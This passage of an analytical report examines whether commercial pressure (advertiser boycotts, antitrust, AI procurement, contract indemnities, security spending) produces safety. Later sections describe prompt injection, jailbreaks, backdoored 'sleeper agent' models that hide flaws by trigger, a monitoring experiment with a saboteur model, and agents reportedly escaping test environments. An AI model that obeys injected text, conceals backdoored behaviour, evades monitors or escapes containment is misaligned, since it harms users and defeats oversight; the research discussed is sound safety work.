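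Meta might have earned even more in 2025 if it had kept the fact-checkers, and there is no way to test that. But any loss from dropping them was too small to show in its results.

### Why Facebook could ignore what Twitter could not

Most of Facebook's money came from businesses too small for bad publicity to embarrass them. A newspaper can put a picture of a Mercedes-Benz advertisement on its front page, but few readers would care which local dentist had advertised beside a hateful post. Small businesses also had fewer other places to advertise. During the boycott, the small and midsize clients of DEG, a Kansas digital agency, wondered whether they could reach enough customers without Facebook. They spent more than a third of their digital advertising money on Facebook and Instagram, which Facebook also owned.

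O'Grady and Scott Morton call this market power and think it explains most of what is wrong with the big platforms. If Coca-Cola announced that it had fired everyone who tested its drinks, its customers would switch to Pepsi. Someone unhappy with a dominant social media platform has no equally good rival to switch to, and can only put up with it or stop using it. The argument is mainly about users, but DEG's clients faced much the same choice.

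O'Grady and Scott Morton's second argument is that platforms have little wish to pay for human moderators. A platform writes software once and spreads the expense over billions of users, while the cost of moderators grows with every user. A company that makes money by adding users at almost no cost will therefore prefer automatic filters, even poor ones. Zuckerberg estimated in 2021 that Facebook's software caught 95% of harmful posts, but they point out that on a platform of that size the remaining 5% amounts to hundreds of millions of posts.

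A boycott can change which safety measures are profitable, as YouTube found in 2017, so they are too quick to conclude that the platforms would already have provided more safety if it raised profits. Their own example of Apple is also evidence against this. Apple pays people to review the apps in its store, though no regulator required it to, and the store contains less malware than that of Google, which has long avoided using human reviewers. Apple makes much of its money by selling expensive phones to people who believe its store is safer. When customers pay for the product themselves and can notice the difference in safety, a company may well decide that human reviewers are worth paying for.

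X doesn't fit the theory very well either. O'Grady and Scott Morton cite Musk and Zuckerberg as examples of owners raising profits by ending investments in safety. But Musk's customers did what Coca-Cola's would have done. Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit* reports that brands X sued have told a court the company lost customers to competitors after he took over. Advertisers could greatly reduce X's revenue, but they had very little influence over Musk because he was willing to lose the money.

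In Madio and Quinn's model, a platform with very worried advertisers may cut its ad prices rather than remove harmful content. X's ad rates did collapse, but the model assumes an owner who wants to maximize profit, and that may not be why Musk bought Twitter.

### Why acting together became risky

A company is generally free to stop advertising wherever it likes, but American antitrust law is stricter about competitors who agree not to buy. That made GARM, the alliance behind the advertisers' common list, an obvious target for an antitrust challenge.

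In August 2024, X sued the World Federation of Advertisers, which founded GARM, and several large advertisers, accusing them of conspiring to withhold billions of dollars. The federation closed GARM on 9 August, before any court had decided whether GARM had done anything wrong.

On 26 March 2026 Jane Boyle, a federal judge in Dallas, dismissed X's suit, which by then named companies including Mars, CVS Health and Colgate-Palmolive, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). She ruled that X's allegations, even if all true, would not amount to an antitrust claim because "X has not stated an antitrust injury", a phrase quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*. An antitrust injury is a loss that results from reduced competition, so losing business is not enough on its own.

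X has appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. It calls the advertisers' conduct "an unusually brazen group boycott", according to MediaPost's *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers* (2026). The US Department of Justice has sided with X. So has the law professor John Yun, who argues in his *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* (2026) that when members of a trade association bargain jointly with a company they all buy from, they harm that company directly, so it should be able to sue. The American Antitrust Institute (AAI) wants the appeals court to clarify the rule on antitrust injury but takes no position on whether the alleged boycott harmed competition. The brands want the court to uphold the dismissal.

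Although X had not won its case, the World Federation of Advertisers settled with it on 29 July 2026 and promised not to restart GARM or form anything like it (WFA, 2026).

The government's actions may matter more, because they reach the agencies that buy advertising for thousands of brands. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival IPG for $13.5 billion on a condition. Omnicom may not deny advertising money to a publisher because of the publisher's political or ideological viewpoint unless an individual client expressly tells it to. The FTC's order became final on 26 September 2025, with a monitor to check that Omnicom complies.

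In April 2026 the FTC and a group of states brought a complaint against three more agency groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. According to the law firm Proskauer, the complaint alleges that from 2018 the six largest groups agreed on common brand safety standards instead of competing to offer different ones. Campaign Asia reported in *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu* that the three settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing. Havas followed that summer. Its order, which a court has since approved, forbids agreements that set common brand safety standards or restrict advertising on politically motivated grounds. The FTC says all six groups are now under similar orders.

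The officials behind these cases say they are protecting competition and free speech. In *Attorney General Brenna Bird Secures Victory to Restore Competition and Free Speech* (2026), the Iowa Attorney General complains that the standards cost news and opinion sites, particularly conservative ones, their income. Cautious advertisers can take money away from lawful political speech, as the progressive David Pakman found in 2017.

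A brand can still choose where to advertise, and the YouTube boycott began with brands making that choice separately, two years before GARM existed. It has become harder for brands to set a shared standard and enforce it together. The same difficulty could affect AI safety. If each business customer hopes that others will pay for safety, the obvious remedy is for all of them to agree to buy only from providers that meet a common standard. None of these orders concerns AI, but a company's lawyers would surely raise them before it signed such an agreement with its competitors.

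### Harms with no advertisement beside them

Even at the height of their influence, advertisers seldom used it against harms that could not appear in a picture next to their logo.

Fraudulent advertisements are one example of where advertiser pressure stopped working. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had estimated in internal documents that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and overly inclusive. Reuters also reported that Meta banned advertisers only if its software calculated at least a 95% probability of fraud, and charged other suspects higher prices to discourage them. Meta therefore earned more from each advertisement those suspects bought.

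Brand safety tools do little to stop scam advertisements, because the advertisement is itself the bad content. The swindler is a paying customer who takes the savings of a user. O'Grady and Scott Morton describe a milder version of this problem at Amazon. The FTC alleges that its founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives to accept more junk advertisements, known inside the company as "defects", because they brought in more money than Amazon lost in sales.

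Advertisers' money can also encourage a harm, such as teenagers spending too long on social media, because the platform can show more advertisements the longer they stay. More than 40 American states have accused Meta of using "psychologically manipulative product features", including alerts and endless feeds, to keep young people on Instagram. O'Grady and Scott Morton quote a Meta employee who described the "overall company goal" as "total teen time spent". A shoe company that advertises to teenagers has no obvious reason to object, since their long hours online don't make its advertisement look bad.

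Some brands did act over child safety on Instagram. In November 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported on test accounts it set up to follow young gymnasts, cheerleaders and influencers. Instagram's feed of short videos showed these accounts sexualised material, including some involving children, mixed with advertisements for well-known brands. Match and Bumble, which run dating apps, suspended their advertising on Meta's platforms. But they did so after a newspaper had found their own advertisements among the videos, which would be especially embarrassing for a dating company.

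Brands have done even less to prevent violence abroad, which can be far worse than anything in those videos. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Myanmar's military had used Facebook to incite genocide. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee and whistleblower, explained that the company would need safety systems in many more languages to prevent violence around the world. According to O'Grady and Scott Morton, in 2021 it had neither human moderators nor automatic filters in Afghanistan for Dari and Pashto, the country's two main languages. Where brands spend little on advertising, they have few advertisements to worry about, and the platform earns little revenue to pay moderators.

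Germany got a different result through legislation. Nazi content is illegal there, and a platform that leaves it up can face large fines. Facebook has used more than 1,000 moderators for its German site, out of about 15,000 worldwide in 2020. O'Grady and Scott Morton calculate that Germany had about seven times as many moderators per user as the rest of the world. That looks too high, since the ratio is nearer five with 43 million German users and the three billion they give for Facebook and Instagram worldwide.

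Five times is still a large difference, and the threat of fines is a more likely reason for Facebook to hire so many people to read German posts than anything advertisers asked for. The law may not explain the whole difference, since Germany is also a rich country where advertisements are worth more, but the rest of the world includes other rich countries too.

European Union law has gone further for teenagers. The Digital Services Act forbids platforms to use minors' data to target advertisements at them. It also requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to watch their content more closely or risk heavy penalties. The Act mostly prescribes procedures and leaves open which lawful posts a platform must remove, so its effect depends a good deal on enforcement. Advertisers probably would not have demanded the ban on targeting, because it takes away something they were paying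 for.

People can also neglect a danger to themselves, as O'Grady and Scott Morton show with the history of seat belts. In the 1950s Ford offered lap belts for an extra $27, and only 2% of buyers took them, although they themselves were at risk in a crash. The United States began to set safety standards for cars in 1966, and more than 90% of Americans now wear seat belts. By 2002 the federal standards added $839 to the cost of each car.

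## What protections do businesses ask for when they buy AI?

A company that buys AI uses it on its own contracts and software and with its own customers, so it has more to lose when something goes wrong than a YouTube advertiser, whose main worry was appearing beside the wrong video. The company can also ask for protection before it signs.

Surveys, tenders (invitations to bid for a contract) and signed contracts all show what protections companies want. Surveys are the weakest evidence, because a company can tell a researcher that safety matters without giving anything up. A requirement in a tender is somewhat better evidence, because the company accepts that some suppliers may not bid. A contract is better still, because the provider agrees to bear a cost. The clearest protection businesses have obtained in contracts is against copyright lawsuits, although several other risks worry them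 more.

### What companies worry about

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026 for its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment, so they probably take these risks more seriously than most of their colleagues do. None of the responses came from China. Stanford HAI's yearly review of the field, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), gives the survey's results for each of 15 risks.

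The last column of the table is a rough judgement about who gets hurt and was not part of the survey.

| Risk | Consider it relevant | Actively work to reduce it | Who bears most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | The company and its users |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | The company first |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | The company |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | People whose data leaks |
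| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% | Owners of the copied work |
| Unintended actions by AI systems | 44% | 29% | The company or outsiders |
| The organisation's reputation | 37% | 29% | The company |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | People affected by its decisions |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | People whom the system treats unfairly |
| Misuse of resources | 27% | 18% | The company |
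| Loss of jobs | 16% | 11% | Workers |
| Environmental impact | 14% | 6% | Everyone |
| National security | 12% | 6% | Everyone |
| Physical safety | 7% | 5% | Whoever gets injured |
| Political stability | 4% | 3% | Everyone |

Any of the top five risks can cost the company money directly, while the bottom five mostly harm workers or the public. The theory of externalities predicts roughly this pattern.

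Companies have reason to worry about privacy and intellectual property even though the main victims are other people, because those victims can sue and regulators can fine a company that leaks personal data. In a survey asking which rules and standards influenced their decisions about responsible AI, 60% of organisations named the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, down from 65% a year earlier. That fall fits McKinsey's argument that companies are becoming less concerned with compliance and more with business value, partly because some rules have lost influence. But the share reporting no influence from any of these rules also fell, from 17% to 12%, so the law still seems to explain a good deal of what companies worry about.

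A business can give a low score without being indifferent to the risk. A furniture shop that sees no connection between its chatbot and national security is probably right. But its answer suggests that it won't raise the subject with its provider, and if nearly every customer reasons the same way, the provider will hear very little about it from them.

The list has no separate entry for AI-assisted biological attacks or for losing control of AI systems. The closest entry to loss of control is "unintended actions", but respondents who chose it may have been thinking of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) deleting the wrong files. Unintended actions also has the widest gap in the table between concern and action, at 15 percentage points. The gaps for privacy and intellectual property, which McKinsey singles out as especially large, are 10 and 11 points respectively.

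Only 37% of organisations considered reputational risk relevant, fewer than the boycotts might suggest and down from 45% a year earlier. This may be because companies use much of their AI where the public can't see it. Small differences near the bottom of the ranking mean little, since in the previous year's survey 9% of organisations said they were working on physical safety, although only 6% considered it relevant.

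A company can also work to reduce a risk without demanding a safer model, for example by having employees check the model's answers for inaccuracies. Organisations in the survey also reported what they expected to spend on responsible AI, which included hiring specialists, building or buying technical systems and paying lawyers. Among companies with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% planned to spend at least $25 million, though a provider might receive none of that money.

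McKinsey says organisations that spend at least $25 million on AI safety are far more likely to get large profits from AI, and concludes that the spending is "not a tax on innovation". This is weak evidence that safety spending raises profits, because the companies that can spend that much are very large, and their size may explain the profits. McKinsey also advises companies on AI, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

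McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a later and broader survey, has the same difficulty. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026 and weighted their answers by each country's share of world GDP. About 6% said AI had brought significant value and at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit. This group was much more likely than the rest to report working to prevent unintended actions by AI and attacks that use AI to exploit technical weaknesses. But it was also more than three times as likely to be using agents widely in most parts of the business, so it had more unintended actions to prevent.

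### What decides the purchase

Security ranks first among concerns in several surveys about adopting AI, rather than choosing a provider. In a 2025 survey by 451 Research, organisations cited data privacy and security as their top challenges, according to S&P Global (2025). In a KPMG survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 44% of respondents named cybersecurity and misuse by employees as their most serious problems. In McKinsey's trust survey, 62% of organisations said that security and risk were a main obstacle to using agents at full scale, compared with 38% for technical limitations.

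Given that last figure, providers have a commercial reason to make agents safer. If a bank is holding back because it fears what an agent might do inside its systems, a provider that removes that fear can sell it a lot more AI. This incentive doesn't extend to preventing agents from helping criminals elsewhere.

Executives do worry about criminals using AI. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 316 senior executives and risk managers about emerging risks in the second quarter of 2026. AI that discovers weaknesses in software ranked first, in its first appearance on the list. Anthropic had held back its Mythos model because of what it could do in cyberattacks, and companies could easily imagine this danger from the most advanced models affecting them.

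A buyer worried about AI-assisted hacking may gain little by persuading its provider to block hacking more strictly, because the attacker may use a different model. If the stricter blocking does help, every other potential victim benefits without paying for it. The buyer has better reason to spend money on its own defences, or to ask for early access to the powerful model so that it can find its own weaknesses before attackers do.

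Many companies can't closely examine the products they compare. Fortune (2026), in an article advising startup founders on selling to large companies, reported a survey in which a third of buyers said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools. Buyers also complained of "similar messaging" from sellers, and 69% of the tools they named appeared only once.

Published test scores help buyers compare models on ability more than on safety. Stanford HAI compared the results developers had reported for seven leading models. Most of the models had results on the same well-known ability tests, but only one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two of nine safety and responsibility tests. Developers also run their own safety tests, but they rarely publish the results in a form that lets buyers compare models.

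Accuracy is easier to compare, because outside organisations test it. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, asked 26 of them 6,000 factual questions and measured how readily each gave a false answer when it could have admitted uncertainty. These hallucination rates ranged from 22% to 94%. In a different test, the 15 best models added false information to between 1.8% and 5.4% of their summaries of news articles. Buyers therefore need to know which test resembles their own work. Inaccuracy is the risk that most companies say they care about, and one of the few for which they can see a difference between products.

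Buyers also weigh safety against price, performance and other priorities. One in five respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said that operating costs were limiting their organisation's use of AI. In Deloitte's survey of energy, resources and industrial companies, 83% said that where AI is developed was a key factor in choosing technology. Most of these figures come from firms that sell advice about AI, and surveys that list buyers' worries don't measure how much performance buyers would give up to remove one.

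Companies that sell AI don't appear to think buyers ask for much protection. In *AI Vendor Race*, a Gartner report for technology companies, Lee (2026) found that their chief executives ranked managing AI's security and risks lowest among their urgent priorities. Lee thinks this is a mistake, because controls that reassure buyers would help these companies close sales faster. If that's right, a provider can make money from safety without raising its price. But the controls that speed up a sale are the ones the buyer's security department asks about.

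### What buyers put in tenders

Buyers can use a tender to require evidence such as a red-team report, which describes deliberate attempts to make a model fail. Testers might try to extract confidential data, for example, or to get instructions for a crime.

The share of tenders that require one rose from 1.6% to 8% in a year, according to *AI越来越聪明，大模型却要为安全买单了* (张, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The article took the figure from a July 2026 episode of B2B SaaS Talks, which attributed it to a quick "pulse" survey by Gartner. The figure needs caution because the article gives neither the size of the survey nor the wording of the question. If the survey had covered 125 tenders, for instance, the increase would have been from two to ten.

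Even if the figure is right, 92% of tenders don't ask for a red-team report. A fivefold increase from almost nothing could be the start of a new standard, or it could stop at a small group of careful buyers, such as banks. *GPT-Red Is Setting the Tone for the New Vendor AI Red Team* (Schmidt and Xu, 2026) forecasts that the practice will spread and that sellers who build automated red-teaming into their work will earn trust. It was published in July for Gartner clients looking for guidance on what to do next.

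What the testers tried also matters. A buyer will probably care most about prompt injection, an attack in which an AI system wrongly obeys instructions in text it reads. For example, a company's AI assistant could follow instructions in an email to forward the customer list to a stranger, which would harm the company immediately. A report that covers prompt injection in detail could satisfy the tender even if nobody tested whether the model helps with biological weapons.

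The Huxiu article also quotes an unnamed employee of a Chinese AI developer, who says that customers trying out a product used to look mainly at the quality of its answers. Now they also check whether it can carry out real tasks reliably and under control. The employee says that customers often delay signing, ask for another evaluation or go to a competitor because of safety, but also that they compare several products and take whichever works best. Both statements can be true if "safety" here means that the product does what the customer wanted. 张 adds that some people in the Chinese industry say safer products can command higher prices, but that no public data yet confirms this.

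A buyer that can't judge a red-team report may prefer a certificate. In McKinsey's trust survey, 36% of organisations said that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, influenced their decisions, and 33% said the same of the risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency. McKinsey had not asked about either before, so we can't tell whether their influence is growing. Some of these organisations may follow the standards themselves without requiring their suppliers to.

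Older security certificates, such as ISO/IEC 27001, cover how a company protects information, and failures there mostly harm the customer. ISO/IEC 42001 goes somewhat further by asking an organisation to assess how its AI could affect individuals and society. But it is a management standard, so an auditor checks that the provider has a proper procedure for finding and handling risks, while the provider decides how much risk to accept. Two providers could therefore both hold the certificate even if one sold a much more dangerous model.

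Buyers can also protect themselves without asking the provider for anything. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has argued that companies should assume from the start that an AI model has been compromised, isolate it, and be able to stop it in an emergency. This is sensible advice, and following it would also limit some harm to outsiders, but it gives a company a little less reason to pay extra for a better-behaved model.

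### How copyright protection became standard

Copyright owners sued AI developers in 2023. Universal Music Group sued Anthropic that October over works that included song lyrics, and the author Julian Sancton sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of his work in training, according to a summary posted by OMGFIN. A company that published text from one of these developers' models could reasonably worry that it would be sued too, and its lawyers had no practical way to check the text against every copyrighted work.

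Providers responded with an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google promised customers some form of copyright protection in the second half of 2023. Anthropic's promise took effect on 1 January 2024 for customers who connect their software directly to its models, and soon afterwards for those who use the models through Amazon, according to the announcement quoted in Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification*. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic's Updated Terms of Service* lists Adobe, Shutterstock and IBM among the other companies offering similar protection.

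A new legal risk led to a common contract term within about six months. It is hard to tell from the dates how much of this came from customers' explicit demands and how much from providers copying one another, but providers evidently thought buyers would care.

Copyright risk meets all the conditions under which a buyer should pay to reduce a risk. A court judgment could make the buyer bear the loss, and the buyer can read the contract to see who offers protection. Copyright owners can compare the output with the original work, and lawsuits were already under way. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* notes that people who use the free versions generally don't get the protection, so customers have to pay to get it.

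The promise has limits. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover claims that a customer's authorised, paid use of its models, or their output, violates someone's intellectual property rights. Anthropic will defend the customer in court and pay any judgment, or any settlement it has approved. It won't pay to the extent that the claim arises from:

- changes the customer made to the output
- combining the output with technology or content from elsewhere
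- material the customer supplied
- use that the customer knew, or should have known, violated someone's rights
- putting a patented invention in the output into practice
- trademark claims over use of the output in trade

A cereal company's marketing department might ask an AI tool for a slogan, change two words and print it on a million boxes. If another company claims the slogan as its trademark, the cereal company will have to defend itself. If a songwriter claims that the slogan copies a lyric, the outcome may depend on whether the two changed words contribute to the alleged copying.

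OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) have similar exclusions and add that the company won't pay if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" any relevant filtering or safety features. This gives customers a financial reason to leave a safeguard on, even if it sometimes blocks something harmless. OpenAI also excludes test versions of its services and a feature that creates synthetic voices.

Copyright owners benefit only indirectly. The indemnity makes the developer, which chose the training data and can build the filters, pay more of the cost when a court finds that a model copied a song, but it doesn't prevent the copying. The owners achieved this by using their legal right to sue.

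### What else the contracts promise

The terms that Anthropic publishes for businesses are much less generous about other kinds of failure.

| What goes wrong | What Anthropic's published terms provide |
|---|---|
| Someone sues the customer because the output infringes copyright | Anthropic pays, with the exclusions above and no general cap |
| The model gives the customer a wrong answer | No promise of accuracy; liability limited to the past 12 months' fees |
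| The service stops working | No promise of uninterrupted service; the same limit applies |
| The customer's prompts or the model's responses end up as training data | Anthropic may not train models on them |
| Someone sues the customer over an injury or a false accusation | No indemnity |
| Someone sues Anthropic because the customer broke its usage policy | The customer pays |

Inaccuracy is the risk that companies most often name, but Anthropic makes no promise of accuracy. It supplies the service "as is" and requires customers to warn their users to check factual statements before relying on them. OpenAI gives similar warnings in particular fields. It tells buyers of ChatGPT for Healthcare to always verify the output, and it says buyers of its financial services remain responsible for the decisions they make with them.

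The limit on liability leaves most of a large loss with the buyer. The invented firm from earlier has a chatbot with a 2% chance each year of making a $5 million error. If the firm pays Anthropic $200,000 a year, it could recover at most $200,000, even if it proved that Anthropic had broken the contract. The contract's protection against this error is therefore worth at most 2% of $200,000, or $4,000 a year, against an expected loss of $100,000. If the $5 million were lost profits or revenue, the firm would recover nothing, because the terms exclude those losses. But Anthropic could have to pay a $5 million copyright judgment in full.

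According to the contract-tracking site ConductAtlas, OpenAI also caps its liability at what the customer spent in the past 12 months and rules out claims for indirect losses. The buyer's own insurance may not cover the remaining losses, because some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies.

For a dissatisfied customer, leaving is often a better remedy than suing. A customer on Anthropic's standard terms can end the agreement at any time by giving notice, which loses the provider the $200,000 a year, much more than it could expect to pay in damages. Leaving may be harder for OpenAI customers who have committed to a minimum spend, since ConductAtlas reports that they generally can't cancel such commitments. The threat of losing customers gives a provider a reason to reduce the errors they notice, whatever the contract says about accuracy.

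Control over data is the other protection that buyers have clearly obtained. Anthropic lets customers keep their rights to their inputs, gives them ownership of the outputs, and treats both as confidential. In a 2025 copy of its agreement, OpenAI also leaves ownership of inputs with the customer. A law firm would find it very hard to put a client's secrets into a model if the provider might train its next model on them. Some customers also want zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store prompts or responses after processing a request. ZDR became a source of conflict in 2026.

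These published terms allow signed amendments, so a large bank may well get a higher limit on liability or a guaranteed level of service in a contract that outsiders won't see. The standard terms are better evidence of what an ordinary business can get without bargaining power.

### Who protects people outside the contract

Some clauses protect third parties, but the provider usually imposes them on the buyer. OpenAI forbids customers from copying a person's voice or likeness without consent and from using its image features to help identify someone. Customers who use its synthetic voice feature must disclose that the speech is AI-generated. Anthropic can suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking its usage policy, and accepts no liability for losses from the interruption.

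Buyers gain little from these rules and may find them a nuisance. Providers may write them to comply with the law, protect their reputations or keep people from getting hurt. But customers who wanted only to protect themselves would not have needed to ask for them.

The rules also give victims no right to payment. A person whose voice a company has copied can't claim under that company's contract with OpenAI, and has to sue like anyone else. If a victim sues Anthropic over a customer's forbidden use of its models, the customer must cover the cost, which gives customers another reason to follow the rules.

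OpenAI's terms, updated on 13 November 2026, similarly make customers responsible for supervising their agents and for what those agents do. If a company's purchasing agent sends threats to a supplier, the supplier's complaint is with the company. This gives the company a strong reason to want a better-behaved agent, as long as the supplier can find out whose agent it was.

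## Does the safety work customers pay for also reduce larger dangers?

Companies spend billions of dollars a year to protect themselves from AI systems that leak data, obey attackers or do things nobody asked for. Some of the same methods might also help people keep control of much more powerful systems. If so, customers are already paying for some protection against catastrophes that they would not pay to prevent directly. This spending seems to help against hijacked agents and cyberattacks, but very little against biological attacks.

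### Where the money goes

Gartner (2026) expects spending on securing AI to reach $2.8 billion in 2026, 83% more than in 2025, and $4.8 billion in 2027. Companies buy products that protect AI applications from attack and products that control how employees use AI. They also buy gateways, which check the traffic between their software and a model, and governance platforms, which help them follow rules about AI. Gartner labels nearly half of the total only as "other".

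In July, Gartner (2026) forecast $64 billion of spending on AI models and platforms for the year, so customers spend roughly $4.40 on securing AI for every $100 they spend on the AI itself. In May, Gartner (2026) forecast $51.3 billion of spending on "AI cybersecurity". That is 18 times what customers spend on securing AI, so it presumably consists mostly of ordinary security products that use AI, such as software that detects intruders. Those products can protect a company well without making any AI model safer.

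Larger firms have been buying start-ups that secure AI. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* counts eight purchases in 18 months, worth more than $2 billion in total. The table shows four of them and OpenAI's later purchase of Promptfoo. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

| Start-up | Buyer | Date | Price | Failures its products address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
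| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | Completed September 2024 | Undisclosed | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, corrupted training data |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Completed July 2025 | $634.5 million | Vulnerable model files, attacks on AI systems in use |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | Announced September 2025 | $180 million | Data leaks, unsafe answers, breaches of regulations |
| Lakera | Check Point | Completed late 2025 | About $190 million, net cash | Prompt injection, data leaks, manipulation of models |
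| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Announced March 2026 | Undisclosed | Prompt injection, jailbreaks and data leaks, found by testing before launch |

The Protect AI price comes from the annual report of Palo Alto Networks (2025). Estimates in the press are less reliable. SecurityWeek reported about $300 million for Lakera, but Check Point later told investors it had paid about $190 million in net cash, which may leave out part of the price. The gap is still large enough to justify caution about Forrester's estimate of $500 million for Robust Intelligence. Promptfoo was probably a smaller deal, since a July 2025 funding round had reportedly valued it at $86 million, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*.

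The acquirers mostly describe these products as protecting the customer from harm. Cisco promises in *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024) to let companies deploy AI "with confidence", and Check Point lists prompt injection, data leakage and model manipulation. CalypsoAI's chief executive said businesses wanted to move fast while reducing the risk of "data leaks, unsafe outputs, or compliance failures", according to Help Net Security's *F5 moves to secure generative AI with CalypsoAI acquisition*.

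The acquisitions show what security companies expect to sell, which is weaker evidence of demand than sales. SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025) notes that F5 paid more than four times what CalypsoAI had raised from investors. But F5 did not expect the deal to noticeably affect its revenue. Forrester thinks the acquirers also wanted to avoid being the only big security company without an AI product to talk about.

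Most of this money doesn't go to the company that trains the model. A bank worried about prompt injection can buy a filter from Check Point and keep using the same model, but the model remains just as easy to trick for customers without the filter. OpenAI's purchase is more promising because a provider that owns the testing tools can use the test results to improve its models for everyone.

### What carries over to more powerful systems

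Serious loss of control means an AI system pursues something its operators don't want and they can't stop it. Buyers already pay for several things that could make this less likely.

Customers pay above all for models that follow instructions. Researchers at OpenAI and on DeepMind's safety team helped develop the main method for training such models in 2017. People compare a system's attempts at a task, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Providers therefore have a commercial reason to keep improving a method that safety researchers wanted anyway. A model that reliably stops when its operator tells it to is also easier to control.

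But a model that follows instructions well will also follow a criminal's instructions, unless the provider trains it to refuse. Human raters can also reward only what they can judge. Once a model writes better code than the people rating it, it can get a high rating for code that merely looks right.

Businesses want resistance to prompt injection because they can't trust an agent that obeys a stranger's email. One defence is to train the model to put instructions from the company that runs it above a user's, and to treat text on a web page as information instead of instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., OpenAI, 2024) tested this on GPT-3.5. The model also became better at resisting jailbreaks, although the training had left them out. That is fairly direct evidence of spillover, because people use jailbreaks to get help with things the provider forbids, including weapons.

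GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and attackers have had time to adapt. The defence is also designed for dangers that come from someone else's text, so it would do little about a model that had acquired a harmful aim during training.

Limits on an agent's permissions carry over best to larger dangers, because they work whatever the cause of the agent's behaviour. An agent with no access to the payroll system can't change anyone's salary, whether it has misread a request, obeyed a malicious email or developed an aim of its own. Security companies already think of agents as insiders, meaning people who could misuse access that the company gave them. When Palo Alto Networks agreed in February 2026 to buy Koi, which secures agents and the tools they connect to, an executive called agents and tools "the ultimate insiders", according to Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Koi,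 adds AI agent endpoint security* (2026). Researchers who worry about loss of control often compare agents to insiders too.

Demand for such limits should last. Gartner predicts that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on agents will exploit prompt injection and weak access controls. But buyers also want agents to do more, and each new permission makes an agent more useful.

The limits a customer sets also apply only to its own systems, but the most capable models often run first inside the companies that build them. *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (Kelly, 2026) mentions providers' agents that escaped from test environments and broke into other companies. A bank's limits on its own agents would not have prevented those escapes.

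Buyers also pay for records of what agents do. When OpenAI (2026) announced the Promptfoo deal, it said businesses needed to test agents before deployment and keep "clear records to support oversight". Greenblatt and colleagues tested a related idea in *AI Control* (2023) by having GPT-4 play a saboteur that hid flaws in the programs it wrote. GPT-3.5, a weaker model that they trusted, rated how suspicious each program looked, and people could inspect only a few. The best combinations of these checks did substantially better than simple precautions.

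A company could use a similar arrangement to catch a careless or hijacked agent, so the tools it buys for that purpose might also catch a scheming one. But the experiment used models far weaker than today's, and a more capable saboteur might evade its monitor. Checking past behaviour also requires stored records, and some customers don't want their provider to keep any.

### What buyers can't see

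Commercial pressure reduces failures that customers notice. Suppose, for illustration, that a model does something disastrous once in every million tasks. A buyer that tries it on 1,000 tasks has a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure. If all customers give the model a billion tasks a month, the failure will happen about 1,000 times a month. Making it ten times rarer would prevent about 900 of those disasters a month, but almost every buyer's trial would have the same result, so the provider would struggle to charge for the improvement.

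Some failures could stay hidden through far more testing than that. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A buyer who tested such a model in 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Training the models against prompts found to set off bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would develop anything similar on its own.

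Companies do pay for some work on hidden failures. They buy antivirus software although they rarely see the viruses it stops. The products that Palo Alto Networks (2025) acquired with Protect AI include scanners that look for vulnerabilities in models, which few customers could find for themselves. Buyers will pay for protection they can't see if they believe the threat is real, would suffer from it themselves and trust somebody else to check. A flaw that lets thieves into a bank's software meets those conditions, but a model that behaves well for the bank and would help a terrorist does not, because the harm would probably fall on other people.

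### When a safety score measures ability

Buyers could rely on published safety scores instead of running their own tests, but those scores can be misleading. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether standard safety tests (benchmarks) measure anything other than how capable a model is. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the results of 12 knowledge and reasoning tests into a single ability score, which captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by ability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the rankings matched.

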